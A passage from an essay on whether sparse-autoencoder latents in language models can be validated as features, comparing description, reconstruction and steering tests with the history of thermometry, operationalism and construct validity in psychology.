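The researchers then chose latents by a method that ignores meaning. They amplified each latent and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Keeping the latents that caused large changes raised the average steering score for Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328, while selecting by output score raised it to 0.233. The other two models also improved more with this method than with the output score.

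After this selection, the correlation between label scores and the percentage gain in steering score was −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. The paper presents this as evidence that interpretability stops mattering among the latents that steer best, but a percentage gain depends on the SAE's original score. If one SAE improves from 0.1 to 0.2 and a more interpretable one from 0.2 to 0.3, the first gains 100% and the second 50%, although the second still steers better. The result therefore shows that more interpretable SAEs don't benefit more from selection, but not whether they steer better afterwards.

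### Matching directions that never fire

A third kind of evidence can also conflict with the control test. When researchers know or can estimate a feature's direction, they often count the feature as recovered if an SAE decoder direction is close enough to it. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) checked whether latents that pass this geometric test have the expected effects.

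Bal mostly used a toy network like those of Elhage and colleagues, in which the true features are known. It compresses 32 features into eight dimensions and learns to represent 22 of them. He trained SAEs with 128 latents on its activations and matched each of the 22 features with the nearest decoder direction, ignoring sign. A match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 counted as a recovery. He then presented each feature alone 500 times and ablated the matching latent.

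A well-trained SAE recovered all 22 features by the 0.90 cosine-similarity standard. But two of the matching latents, with similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, never fired when their feature was present, so ablating them changed nothing. In an SAE that Bal deliberately trained badly, 17 of the 22 nearest latents (77%) never fired. Few of those 17 features passed the 0.90 standard, although the paper's abstract describes them as having passed. When Bal repeated the experiment with a more reproducible procedure, 18 features passed and three of their latents never fired.

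The geometry of superposition explains the two failures in the good SAE. Toy networks often store two features as opposite directions, and in this one features 1 and 8 had a cosine of −0.9998. The SAE learned one latent along their shared line. It fired whenever feature 1 was present but never for feature 8, because an SAE's latents cannot take negative values. Bal's matching ignored the sign, so it counted the same latent as recovering both features.

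Bal's description of such a latent as "causally inert" holds only for ablation. When he forced the latent to a negative value, which it never takes on its own, the output for feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average. A researcher could therefore use the latent to steer feature 8 but not to monitor it. The matching procedure also considers only the nearest latent, and one of the other 127 may well fire for feature 8.

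Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts with eight example prompts for and against each. Here he had to estimate the concepts' directions, and he lowered the required similarity to 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and one of the seven latents never fired when its concept was present, but seven is too few to estimate how often this happens. A single decoder direction was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so being the nearest match is weak evidence that a latent stands for a concept.

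### Why firing does not determine effect

Better labels and better matching would resolve some of these disagreements. But even if we knew exactly when a unit fires and what the network outputs each time, we might still be unable to determine the unit's effect.

Suppose two networks share a layer that computes two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, which are equal on every natural input. One network outputs $F = h_1$ and the other outputs $G = h_2$. On any natural input, the activation is (*t*, *t*) and both networks output *t*, so recording only activations and outputs gives the same data for both. If we add 2 to the first coordinate when the activation is (3, 3), the first network's output rises from 3 to 5 while the second's stays at 3. The first coordinate therefore predicts the output perfectly on natural inputs in both networks, but steering along it changes the output only in the first.

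Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Let *H* be the activation, *F*(*H*) some output of the network, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and Δ(*H*) the edit that a researcher adds to the activation. For small edits, the average effect on the output is approximately

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\right]$$

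where the gradient ∇*F* contains the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. Guo and colleagues call $\alpha$ the intervention's attribution.

Natural activations show how *F* behaves only along the directions in which they differ from one another. In the example, that is the diagonal. The theorem says that if the average edit has any component outside the space that these differences span, the recorded activations and outputs are compatible with *every* value of $\alpha$, positive or negative. The proof adds something to *F* that is zero on all natural activations. In the example, one can use

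$$F_s = h_1 + s\,(h_2 - h_1)$$

The bracket is always zero on natural inputs, so we can't determine *s* from the data. But raising the first coordinate by 1 changes the output by 1 − *s*. With *s* = 0, this is the network that responds to steering, and with *s* = 1, it is the one that doesn't. With *s* = 2, steering lowers the output.

The result applies to any score calculated from natural activations and outputs alone, including correlations and probe accuracy. It also helps explain the dormant pathway in Makelov and colleagues' tiny network, where the natural activations also lie on a single line and the misleading patch moves the activation off it.

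How much this matters in practice depends on how many directions natural activations vary in. If they varied at least slightly in every direction, no edit would fall outside their span, and the theorem would not apply. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, almost all of a typical steering edit fell outside the span, but they had divided their prompts into groups of at most eleven. The differences within a group that size can span at most ten dimensions, and a larger sample would span more.

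The theorem also concerns what the data could show about an *unknown* function. Researchers who have a model's weights can calculate its gradients directly, with one backward pass per prompt, so the theorem limits them only if they rely on a unit's firing to infer its effect.

### Three ways a prediction from firing goes wrong

Guo and colleagues next ask why predictions from firing differ from gradients in real models. They fit a linear probe that predicts the output from how strongly the activation points along a latent's direction, then multiply the probe's slope by the size of the edit to get a prediction. They prove that the difference between this prediction and the attribution equals the sum of three terms. The table gives one of their examples of each term.

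| Source of the gap | Natural activations | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output curves, so the slope across inputs differs from the local slopes | −1 or 1 | $h^3$ | add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Something the edit leaves alone normally varies along with what the probe reads | (*t*, *t*) | $h_2$ | add 1 to $h_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| The edit is larger on inputs where the network is more sensitive, or smaller | 0 or 2 | $h^2/4$ | set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

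In real models, the problem in the middle row often arises because probes and edits cover different tokens. Here the probe reads only the last token of the prompt, while ablation removes a latent from every token after the first. If the latent fires only on earlier tokens, the probe predicts no change, even if those earlier firings matter.

The last row also shows that attribution can misestimate the effect of an intervention. When the activation is 2, ablating it lowers the output from 1 to 0. When the activation is 0, ablating it changes nothing. The average effect is therefore −0.5, as the probe predicted. The attribution gives −1 because it extrapolates the slope at 2 down to 0.

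For small edits to real models, however, gradients did far better. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. For each task they took the ten latents with the steepest probe slopes and steered along their directions in small steps. The probe's slope was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the real effect, depending on the model. The gradient had the right sign for all 380 combinations of latent and task. With stronger steering, at five times a latent's highest natural activation, the gradient's estimate was off by more than half for most latents in a separate selection.

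They also compared the methods on ablating single latents. Among ablations that had any effect, gradients correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, while probes did so in only 17–35%. This is worse than guessing, but reversing the probes' predictions would not make them good. A prediction of zero counted as wrong, and in three of the four models, the probe predicted almost no change for 29–37% of latents even though the gradient indicated a change. Nearly all of these latents never fired on the last token.

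Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. A statistical method that ranks latents by their association with the output selected 39 latents for this kind of task. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, but the pattern is more general. They also chose up to ten latents per task and ablated them together on new prompts. On every task and model, latents chosen by attribution had a larger effect than those chosen by correlation or probe slope.

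### Errors, poor choices and differences in role

Some disagreements come from measurement errors. Bal matched a latent with feature 8, but if the matching procedure takes the sign into account, the latent points away from feature 8 and should not be expected to fire. Wrong labels also cause disagreements, because a latent cannot be expected to produce text about a concept it never detected. The experiments with Stack Exchange tags suggest that wrong labels account for a good part of the poor results in AxBench. Correcting the test removes these disagreements without changing the unit.

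In other cases the tests may be accurate but the researcher has picked a poor unit. The probes in AxBench do detect concepts and do steer badly. But ReFT-r1 found directions in the same layers that, on average, detect concepts about as well and steer far better, so the failure comes from the probe's direction, not the concept. Similarly, if an SAE has split French among several narrower latents, each will miss most French text, but a direction that combines them might pass both tests. Researchers can check for a poor choice by looking for another unit in the same network that does better.

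The disagreements that remain after better measurement and selection reflect real differences in role. The "primary" latent is the clearest case. Later layers seem to use it to identify the word the model has just read, and so to predict "school". Relabelling it as a latent that writes "primary" would be wrong, and replacing it with a latent that does write "primary" would mean studying something else. The pattern across layers suggests that such differences are common, as expected in a network that starts with the current word and has to end with the next one. A unit can also carry information that the network doesn't use. In the network that outputs $h_2$, the first coordinate always matches the output, but the network never reads it.

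No study has measured how much each of these causes contributes, and the answer probably depends on the kind of property. Jørgensen and Hansen's tags are mostly topics, and a text about baseball usually continues to be about baseball. A latent that detects the topic can therefore also help the model continue it, which may be why good matches steered well even without the output-score filter. A latent that detects a single word is less likely to help the model produce that word next, because a word like "primary" rarely follows itself.

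French is more like a topic in that French text usually continues in French. If a latent fires on nearly all French text but adding its direction to an English prompt leaves the output in English, the researcher should first check the strength of the edit and try other French directions. If none of them works, the network may represent the language of its input separately from whatever makes it produce text in that language.

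## Whether each test defines its own concept: the lesson of temperature

If a network detects French with one part and produces it with another, perhaps the description test and the control test are about different things. This idea is a specific case of operationalism, the American physicist Percy Bridgman's view that the procedure used to measure a concept fixes its meaning.

### Bridgman on length

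Bridgman came to the idea through his work on high pressures. Hasok Chang's *Operationalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) recounts that Bridgman reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, at which every known gauge broke down. He had to invent new gauges with no old ones to check them against. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

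Bridgman's main example was length. We measure a house by laying a rod along it again and again. A surveyor measures a large piece of land by sighting distant points and calculating from the angles, which assumes that light travels in straight lines. We get the distance to the Moon from the time light takes to go there and back. Bridgman held that these were different concepts and that, strictly speaking, each needed its own name. He accepted the single word "length" as long as the procedures agreed, within experimental error, wherever their ranges overlapped. But he regarded this agreement as a practical reason to keep one word, not as proof that the procedures measured one thing.

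On this view there are three concepts of a feature, which we could call description-features, reconstruction-features and control-features. The "primary" latent in Gemma 2 2B is a description-feature for the word "primary" but not a control-feature for writing it. These two facts are compatible, just as a person can be both tall and light. The tests never disagree, because each one tests for a different kind of feature.

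Bridgman's justification for using one word also does not apply here. Researchers can run the description test and the control test on the same latent, so the tests' ranges overlap completely, but in AxBench success at one did not predict success at the other. A strict follower of Bridgman would tell researchers not to use "feature" without a prefix.

### What goes wrong if the procedure is the concept

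Most philosophers had turned against operationalism by the middle of the 20th century. One objection, from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, is that it multiplies concepts without end. Applied to features, it would produce more than three concepts. One version of the label score uses 14 text windows and another uses eight passages, so each would define its own kind of description-feature. Steering a latent at twice its normal strength and at ten times its normal strength would define two kinds of control-feature.

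Random seeds make this worse, because if each training run is a separate procedure, no latent in one SAE is the same feature as any latent in another. The nine SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on one layer of Pythia 160M contain 294,912 latents in total, and some pairs from different SAEs are almost identical. In one pair, the latents' directions have a similarity of 0.97 and both latents fire on adverbs of frequency such as "often", with label scores of 0.94 and 0.99. It would be odd to have to treat this pair the same as one with a similarity of 0.10, in which one latent is for abbreviated country names and the other has nothing to do with countries.

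Bridgman had a partial answer. He thought that we can't know in advance which details of a procedure matter, not that all of them do. His example was measuring a moving streetcar by jumping on with a metre stick. Only experiment can tell us whether it matters if we jump on from behind or let the car pick us up in front. Paulo and Belrose ran that kind of experiment on seeds, and found that the seed matters for some latents but not others. But where it does matter, an operationalist can only record two concepts, and can't ask whether one of the SAEs missed something.

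The philosopher Donald Gillies objects that if a procedure defines a concept, the procedure can't be mistaken. Most people would say the fuzzing test was flawed when the position of the marks gave away the answer, so that a rule that didn't use the text beat the language-model judges. But for a strict operationalist, being a description-feature just means passing that test, flaw included. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, realists about measurement add that if procedures defined concepts, scientists couldn't make sense of what they themselves say about errors, or about newer instruments being more accurate than older ones.

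Hempel also worried that results from one test could no longer be applied elsewhere. Science explains a great deal with few concepts because laws connect them, and a concept tied to one procedure connects to very little. Michigan Tech's *Operationism*, a set of course notes on Hempel, calls this a loss of "systematic import". Suppose a researcher ablates the French latent of one SAE and the model gets worse at French. If "French" in that SAE is a concept of its own, a colleague with a different SAE learns nothing from the result. The researcher also learns little about the *network*, which was the reason for training an SAE.

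These objections refute operationalism as a theory of meaning, but not Bridgman's advice to check before assuming that two procedures measure the same thing. He cared more about the advice than the theory. He later admitted that the sentence about operations went too far, and told a conference in 1953, "I feel that I have created a Frankenstein".

### Definitions that researchers can revise

Psychologists used the idea in a milder form. Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, measured hunger as the time since the last feeding. He chose this measure because he could control it, not because he believed that hunger is a number of hours. Such a definition allows for exceptions, such as a sick rat that isn't hungry after a day without food. The philosopher Uljana Feest describes definitions of this kind as partial and temporary statements of which signs a scientist will rely on.

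*Understanding AI from the Inside* takes this attitude to features, treating the existing methods for finding them as "operational approximations" and leaving open what mathematical form features take. It also warns that a structure which passes the tests may be only one of several in the network that represent the same concept. This attitude avoids Hempel's objections because two SAEs can be attempts to find the same features, and either can be wrong.

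But a temporary definition still has to define something. In the 1950s, psychologists began to measure one concept with several procedures and to trust the concept more when the results agreed. *Operationism again* objects that agreement means nothing without some prior idea of what the procedures have in common. A thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly might both read 37 without measuring the same thing. So researchers seem to need to know what a feature is before they can tell whether their tests detect it, but they can find out what it is only by using those tests.

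### Checking a thermometer without a thermometer

Early makers of thermometers had the same difficulty. They wanted to know the temperature, *X*, but could see only the height of a column of liquid, *Y*. They needed a rule, $X = f(Y)$, to infer the temperature from the height. But they could test the rule only by comparing *Y* with the true *X*, which they could learn only from a thermometer whose rule they already trusted. Philosophers call this the coordination problem.

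Thermometer makers marked 0 where water freezes and 100 where it boils, and divided the space between into equal parts. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's 2004 book about this history, reproduces the following readings for three liquids in the same conditions.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
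| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The thermometers agree at the ends of the scale because their makers set them to agree there. Setting the upper end was difficult because water can get hotter than its usual boiling point without boiling, so boiling water did not have a single temperature until people learned how to prevent this. The chemist Henry Cavendish recommended exposing the thermometer only to the steam.

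In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which thermometer liquid was most accurate by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts. On his scale, which put boiling at 80, a mixture that should have been at 40 gave 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one. De Luc concluded that mercury was the best. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that such mixtures were warmer than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. Testing these theories by measuring the water's temperature would have required a thermometer already known to be accurate.

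Henri Victor Regnault got further in the 1840s with a weaker test. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, without trying to show that any of them was right. His principle was that a real property has just one value in a given situation. Mercury thermometers failed this test, because when an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C, so Regnault used air.

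Regnault's check needed no theory of heat, but it could only rule out types of thermometer. Two types might both have passed and still disagreed with each other, or every type might have failed. The check also didn't show that air expands evenly with temperature. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains, there was always something else to vary, and at some point Regnault had to judge that the agreement was good enough to build on. He even used mercury thermometers inside his apparatus to correct for a little air in some thin tubes. This was reasonable because mercury and air thermometers agree well at low temperatures and the correction was small.

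William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, later gave temperature a theoretical definition based on the relation between heat and work, without reference to any particular substance. He and James Joule then used ordinary thermometers to measure how gases change temperature as they expand, and from the results worked out how far a gas thermometer departs from the new scale. Thermometers that nobody had fully justified thus helped to establish the standard that corrected them. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists use what they have, in this case the feeling of hot and cold, to build something better, which they then use to revise the starting point.

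### Fixed points for features

The forum post *what makes a good measurement device* compares interpretability tools with thermometers because both replace a rough human judgement. A thermometer replaces a finger in the water, and an automated label replaces a person looking at what a neuron responds to. If the comparison holds, researchers need cases where they know the right answer without running the test, much as freezing and boiling water provide fixed points for a thermometer.

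The obvious candidates are small networks in which the researchers choose the features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* used artificial data of this kind to interpret the disagreement between SAEs trained from different seeds. When the true features were confined to a few dimensions, SAEs found the space those features occupied but not the individual features. An unstable latent in a real SAE may therefore reflect structure that the SAE divides arbitrarily, rather than a failure to find any structure.

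These fixed points can be unreliable, just as the boiling point is when water superheats. Bal's toy network received 32 features and learned to represent only 22, so putting a feature into the data doesn't guarantee that the network contains it. Large language models also may not resemble networks trained on artificial data, whereas water boils in much the same way in a laboratory and in a kitchen.

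The two ends of a language model are another kind of fixed point, because researchers know exactly which token goes in and which probabilities come out. They can check a latent near the input against the token and one near the output against the prediction. Latents in between are harder to check, as thermometers are between their fixed points. This may be related to the low scores that middle-layer latents received on both counts in the experiment by Arad and colleagues.

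### Regnault's check, applied to SAEs and neurons

Researchers can copy Regnault's check almost directly by training several SAEs of the same type and seeing whether they agree. As with thermometers, the type matters, and SAEs with a sparsity penalty did better than those that keep the *k* largest latents. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper that this check should become routine. With suitable design choices, they reached a consistency of 0.80 even for *k*-largest SAEs. Their score is an average similarity between matched latents, so it isn't comparable with the 30% and 42% that Paulo and Belrose reported, which are shares of latents above a threshold.

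The check also applies to single latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* pooled the latents of many SAEs, kept those most likely to reappear, and built new SAEs from them. After brief further training, the new SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones. The stable latents were also easier to describe. Explanations of unstable latents mentioned substrings (fragments of words) 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones.

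Regnault did something similar when he kept using mercury thermometers at temperatures where they agreed with air thermometers. But unstable latents also fire less often, and some may correspond to features that are too rare in the training data for an SAE to learn reliably. Those could be the features that matter to anyone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

The description test can have a consistency check too. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, designed one for neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. To find out which neurons respond to a Python construct such as the `for` loop, he generates prompts that contain it (set A), prompts where the same word appears in another role, for example inside a comment (set B), and ordinary code (set C). If a neuron's activation on ordinary code has mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, its response to the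 loop is

$$\text{mean}_A(z) - \text{mean}_B(z), \qquad z = \frac{x - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

A response of 2 means that the loop raises the neuron's activation by two of its ordinary spreads more than the bare word does. The responses of all the neurons form the construct's profile. Wilam then draws the prompts again, with the same core code but different surroundings, and computes the distance between the two profiles:

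$$d = \sqrt{2(1 - \cos)}$$

where cos is their cosine similarity. If it is 0.98, *d* is 0.2, and a difference of 0.6 between two stages of training is three times what a fresh set of prompts would produce. An untrained copy of the network provides a further baseline.

The check also showed an effect similar to that of the glass. When Wilam changed the proportions in which nesting, names and other surroundings occur, the profiles typically moved by 2.34 times the distance *d*. So a statement about which neurons respond to `for` loops is incomplete unless it describes the code around the loops.

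Consistent results can't show that a procedure is right. Thermometers stuck at 20°C always agree with each other, and the archetypal SAE looked stable for much the same reason. Stable latents, neurons and trained probes could also each be consistent and still give different answers about French, and Regnault's method couldn't have resolved that difference.

### What a theory would have to do

Physicists used thermodynamics to work out what temperature was and how far each instrument's reading would depart from it. A theory of features would similarly have to predict the result of each test. The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues does part of this for reconstruction, since it predicts when SAEs of different sizes should contain the same directions. Guo and colleagues did part of it for the relation between firing and effect. Their three terms quantify the gap between a probe's prediction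 and a gradient and identify its sources.

Small iterations have already happened. Absorption led researchers to examine the limits on active latents, and loosening those limits brought back some split features. A fault in one test led to a better account of the instrument, and then to a better instrument. But this is knowledge about SAEs, closer to learning how glass expands than to learning what heat is.

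### Where the comparison fails

The coordination problem arose in thermometry because investigators such as Regnault could not observe *X*, the temperature, directly. By contrast, *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that anyone who runs a neural network can see every neuron, every connection, and what is active at each moment, though nobody really knows how the whole thing works. Researchers can also repeat a run exactly, compute the effect of any edit, or randomise the weights and start over. They have every number that could bear on whether the network contains a feature, but they lack an account of which facts about those numbers would make it true that it does.

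That makes some disputes easier to settle than Regnault's were. If two methods disagree about whether a later layer reads a certain direction, someone can calculate whether it does. But more data of the same kind won't settle whether a direction should count as a feature if the network reads it only under an artificial edit.

Thermometer makers also had rough knowledge of heat to check their instruments against. In the 18th century the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his conversion to Fahrenheit put one furnace at 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Frederic Daniell had no fully trustworthy instrument for such heat, but he knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, so he could see that Wedgwood's figure for its melting point was far too high. Other methods gave lower temperatures that agreed with one another, although each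 method was as poorly established as Wedgwood's. People have no comparable rough knowledge of what a French direction should do in layer 20, even though they know what French looks like. They can infer at most that a model that answers in good French must distinguish it somehow.

Temperature is also a single quantity, so a thermometer calibrated in water works in milk. But there are many kinds of features, and a procedure that is reliable for a French feature may fail for a coffee or deception feature. Regnault's principle of single value may not apply to features either. If a layer represents the time of year as a circle, two SAEs can place their directions differently and both describe it correctly, just as two maps of one town can use different grids, so their disagreement would not be evidence against either.

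Finally, Regnault's thermometers were all supposed to show the same number, so if one read 360.5 and another read 354, at least one was wrong. When a latent detects "primary" but makes the model write "school", the two tests give different results, and neither has to be wrong. To count the difference as an error, a researcher needs a reason to expect one underlying attribute of the latent to determine both results.

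## Whether the tests measure one hidden attribute: construct validity

Psychologists often need such reasons, because they study attributes that no single test defines. Anxiety shows in sweating palms, in what friends notice and in answers to a questionnaire, but none of these is anxiety itself. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct, and a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct its users think it measures. If being a French feature is a construct, the description, reconstruction and control tests could be three imperfect measures of it. Theorists disagree about what would show that they are.

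### A network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl wrote *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) for testers who have no agreed standard to check a test against. They hold that we say what a construct is by stating the laws in which it occurs, some of which must involve observable things. They call the system of laws a nomological network.

In their example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Suppose it also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair the student's thinking, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. We would expect these results if the test measured proneness to anxiety rather than ambition.

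The nomological network also determines when two procedures measure the same thing. No single procedure can measure the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a laboratory, but physicists call both quantities temperature because one theory covers them. Cronbach and Meehl can therefore reject the operationalist view that each procedure defines its own concept.

A network for "French feature" might contain these laws:

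- The unit fires on French about any subject, and stays silent on Italian and on English with French loanwords.
- Removing the unit harms the model's predictions of French more than its predictions of other languages.
- The later components that raise the probability of French words read the unit.
- The unit appears in training at about the time the model gets better at French.
- A model that never saw French has no such unit.

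The description test covers the first law and the control test covers the second, while the last three need other experiments. Together, these tests would exclude many rival explanations. For example, a unit that responds to accented letters might satisfy the second law but would not activate on French typed without accents.

But nobody has agreed on such a list, and Cronbach and Meehl warn that users of a construct who assume different laws can't validate a test together. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, they can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a test measures aggressiveness. Likewise, a researcher who thinks a French feature must be able to make the output French will count failed steering against a latent, but a colleague who thinks the feature only has to detect French won't.

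*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) recommends this approach for studying language model capabilities such as reasoning. A common objection is that psychologists' networks are too sparse to determine what their terms mean. Freiesleben replies that psychologists struggle to give the same people many different tests, whereas running another test on the same language model is easy. Testing a latent again is even easier. But correlations form a network only when researchers have a theory of which ones to expect, and for features that theory is mostly missing.

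### An attribute that causes the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A correlation between the attribute and the scores is not enough. For example, tall people tend to weigh more, but bathroom scales don't measure height.

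If the label score measures whether a latent reflects something the network has learned, then by the causal condition, replacing a trained network with a random one should lower the score, because it removes the learning. In the largest model that Heap and colleagues tested, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, so the label score is a poor measure of that attribute.

Borsboom and colleagues also want researchers to study the processes by which the attribute affects the score. In psychology most of these processes are hidden, but in a network a researcher can follow the whole chain from the text to the activation, the latent's firing, the judge's guess and the score. One flaw found in this chain was that the position of the marks in the fuzzing test gave away the answer.

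The requirement that the attribute exist is harder to meet, because someone has to say which attribute it is. The attribute might be that later layers use the unit's activity as a sign that the text is French. The control test would then measure it fairly directly, and the description test less directly. The reconstruction test would be a doubtful measure, because the object dictionary for the cubes and eggs rebuilt every activation without matching what the next layer used. If the attribute were instead, for example, being one of the atoms from which the activations are built, the reconstruction test would be the best measure.

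Freiesleben thinks the causal account demands too much for a capability like reasoning, since it is unclear what having reasoning as an internal attribute would mean for a model. Freiesleben grants that interpretability research partly supports the account by finding mechanisms for narrow concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. But that support can't help here, because the claim to have found a Golden Gate Bridge feature rests on the same tests whose validity is in question.

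There may also be no hidden attribute behind the scores. Socioeconomic status, for example, combines income, education and occupation. These make up a person's status instead of resulting from it, so a weak correlation between income and education does not mean the measure has failed. Researchers could similarly average a latent's results on the three tests and call the average its feature score. This might be convenient for ranking latents, but low agreement between the tests would then not be evidence of a fault in any of them. Agreement matters if researchers claim that one attribute produces all three results.

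### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) introduced a way to check whether different tests measure the same attribute. They observe that every score reflects both the trait a test is meant to measure and the method it uses. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The ratings probably reflected what classmates thought of a child in general. To detect this effect of the method, a researcher needs to measure at least two traits with at least two methods.

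For features, the candidate units take the place of the children, the concepts are the traits, and the tests are the methods. Suppose a researcher takes 500 latents from one layer and scores each of them for French, law and cooking in three ways:

- **Description (D):** how well the latent's firing separates texts with the concept from texts without it.
- **Reconstruction (R):** how much the SAE's error on texts with the concept rises when the researcher removes the latent.
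- **Control (C):** how much more of the concept a judge finds in the model's output when the researcher adds the latent's direction.

Each latent then has nine scores. Correlating every pair of scores across the 500 latents gives 36 correlations. Nine of them compare the same concept under different tests, nine compare different concepts under the same test, and the other 18 differ in both concept and test. The researcher also repeats each test with new texts and prompts and correlates the two sets of results, which gives a reliability for each of the nine scores.

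Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. Scores for the same concept from different tests should correlate well above zero. These correlations should be higher than those between different concepts under different tests, and also higher than those between different concepts under the same test. Finally, the concepts should be related in the same way under every test, so if French correlates more strongly with law than with cooking under one test, it should do so under the others.

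The numbers in the next two tables are invented. Bold marks the same concept under different tests, and brackets mark reliabilities.

**Invented table 1: scores for the same concept agree across tests**

| | D French | D law | D cooking | R French | R law | R cooking | C French | C law | C cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D French | (0.93) | | | | | | | | |
| D law | 0.16 | (0.90) | | | | | | | |
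| D cooking | 0.17 | 0.16 | (0.94) | | | | | | |
| R French | **0.63** | 0.06 | 0.06 | (0.85) | | | | | |
| R law | 0.06 | **0.56** | 0.06 | 0.30 | (0.84) | | | | |
| R cooking | 0.07 | 0.06 | **0.72** | 0.31 | 0.31 | (0.90) | | | |
| C French | **0.72** | 0.06 | 0.07 | **0.56** | 0.06 | 0.06 | (0.80) | | |
| C law | 0.06 | **0.56** | 0.06 | 0.05 | **0.49** | 0.06 | 0.15 | (0.78) | |
| C cooking | 0.07 | 0.06 | **0.72** | 0.06 | 0.06 | **0.64** | 0.15 | 0.15 | (0.81) |

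**Invented table 2: scores from the same test agree across concepts**

| | D French | D law | D cooking | R French | R law | R cooking | C French | C law | C cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D French | (0.92) | | | | | | | | |
| D law | 0.58 | (0.90) | | | | | | | |
| D cooking | 0.52 | 0.58 | (0.93) | | | | | | |
| R French | **0.15** | 0.01 | 0.02 | (0.92) | | | | | |
| R law | 0.02 | **0.12** | 0.02 | 0.73 | (0.86) | | | | |
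| R cooking | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.20** | 0.73 | 0.65 | (0.88) | | | |
| C French | **0.20** | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.12** | 0.01 | 0.02 | (0.84) | | |
| C law | 0.02 | **0.12** | 0.02 | 0.01 | **0.09** | 0.01 | 0.57 | (0.80) | |
| C cooking | 0.02 | 0.01 | **0.15** | 0.01 | 0.01 | **0.12** | 0.65 | 0.57 | (0.82) |

In the first table, the lowest bold number is 0.49 and the highest correlation between different concepts is 0.31. A latent that detects French well also tends to matter for rebuilding French and to turn the output French, but it has no such tendency for law or cooking. We would expect this result if each concept has its own attribute that affects all three tests. It would not prove that each concept has only one attribute, because two attributes that usually occur in the same latents would produce similar numbers.

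In the second table, a latent's reconstruction score for French predicts its reconstruction score for cooking much better than it predicts its control score for French. This suggests that the tests mostly measure something other than the concepts. The reconstruction test probably measures how often and how strongly a latent fires. A latent that fires often and strongly adds a lot to the reconstruction of any text, so removing it raises the error on French, law and cooking alike. To correct for this, the researcher could subtract the rise in error on texts without the concept and run the analysis again. The other tests may also be biased. If the texts with a concept are longer than the comparison texts, any latent that fires more on long texts will look like a detector of all three concepts. If the judge gives credit for fluency, directions that do little damage to the text will score well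 for every concept.

### Choosing the units and the tests

These correlations also depend on which latents the researcher picks. Few latents in a random sample of 500 would have anything to do with French, so the bold numbers for French would depend on a handful of them. If the researcher kept only latents with high description scores, those scores would vary too little to correlate much with anything. The sample should include strong, weak and irrelevant latents for each concept. It should also come from one layer or be analysed layer by layer, since Arad and colleagues found that what latents respond to and the effects they have change in opposite ways from early to late layers.

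Campbell and Fiske want the methods to be as independent as possible, but some pairs of these tests are more independent than others. The description test depends on a latent's encoder, the control test depends on its decoder direction, and the reconstruction test depends on both. A latent that never fires on French can't reduce the error on French, so the description and reconstruction tests agree partly by construction. Agreement between description and control would be stronger evidence that the tests measure one attribute.

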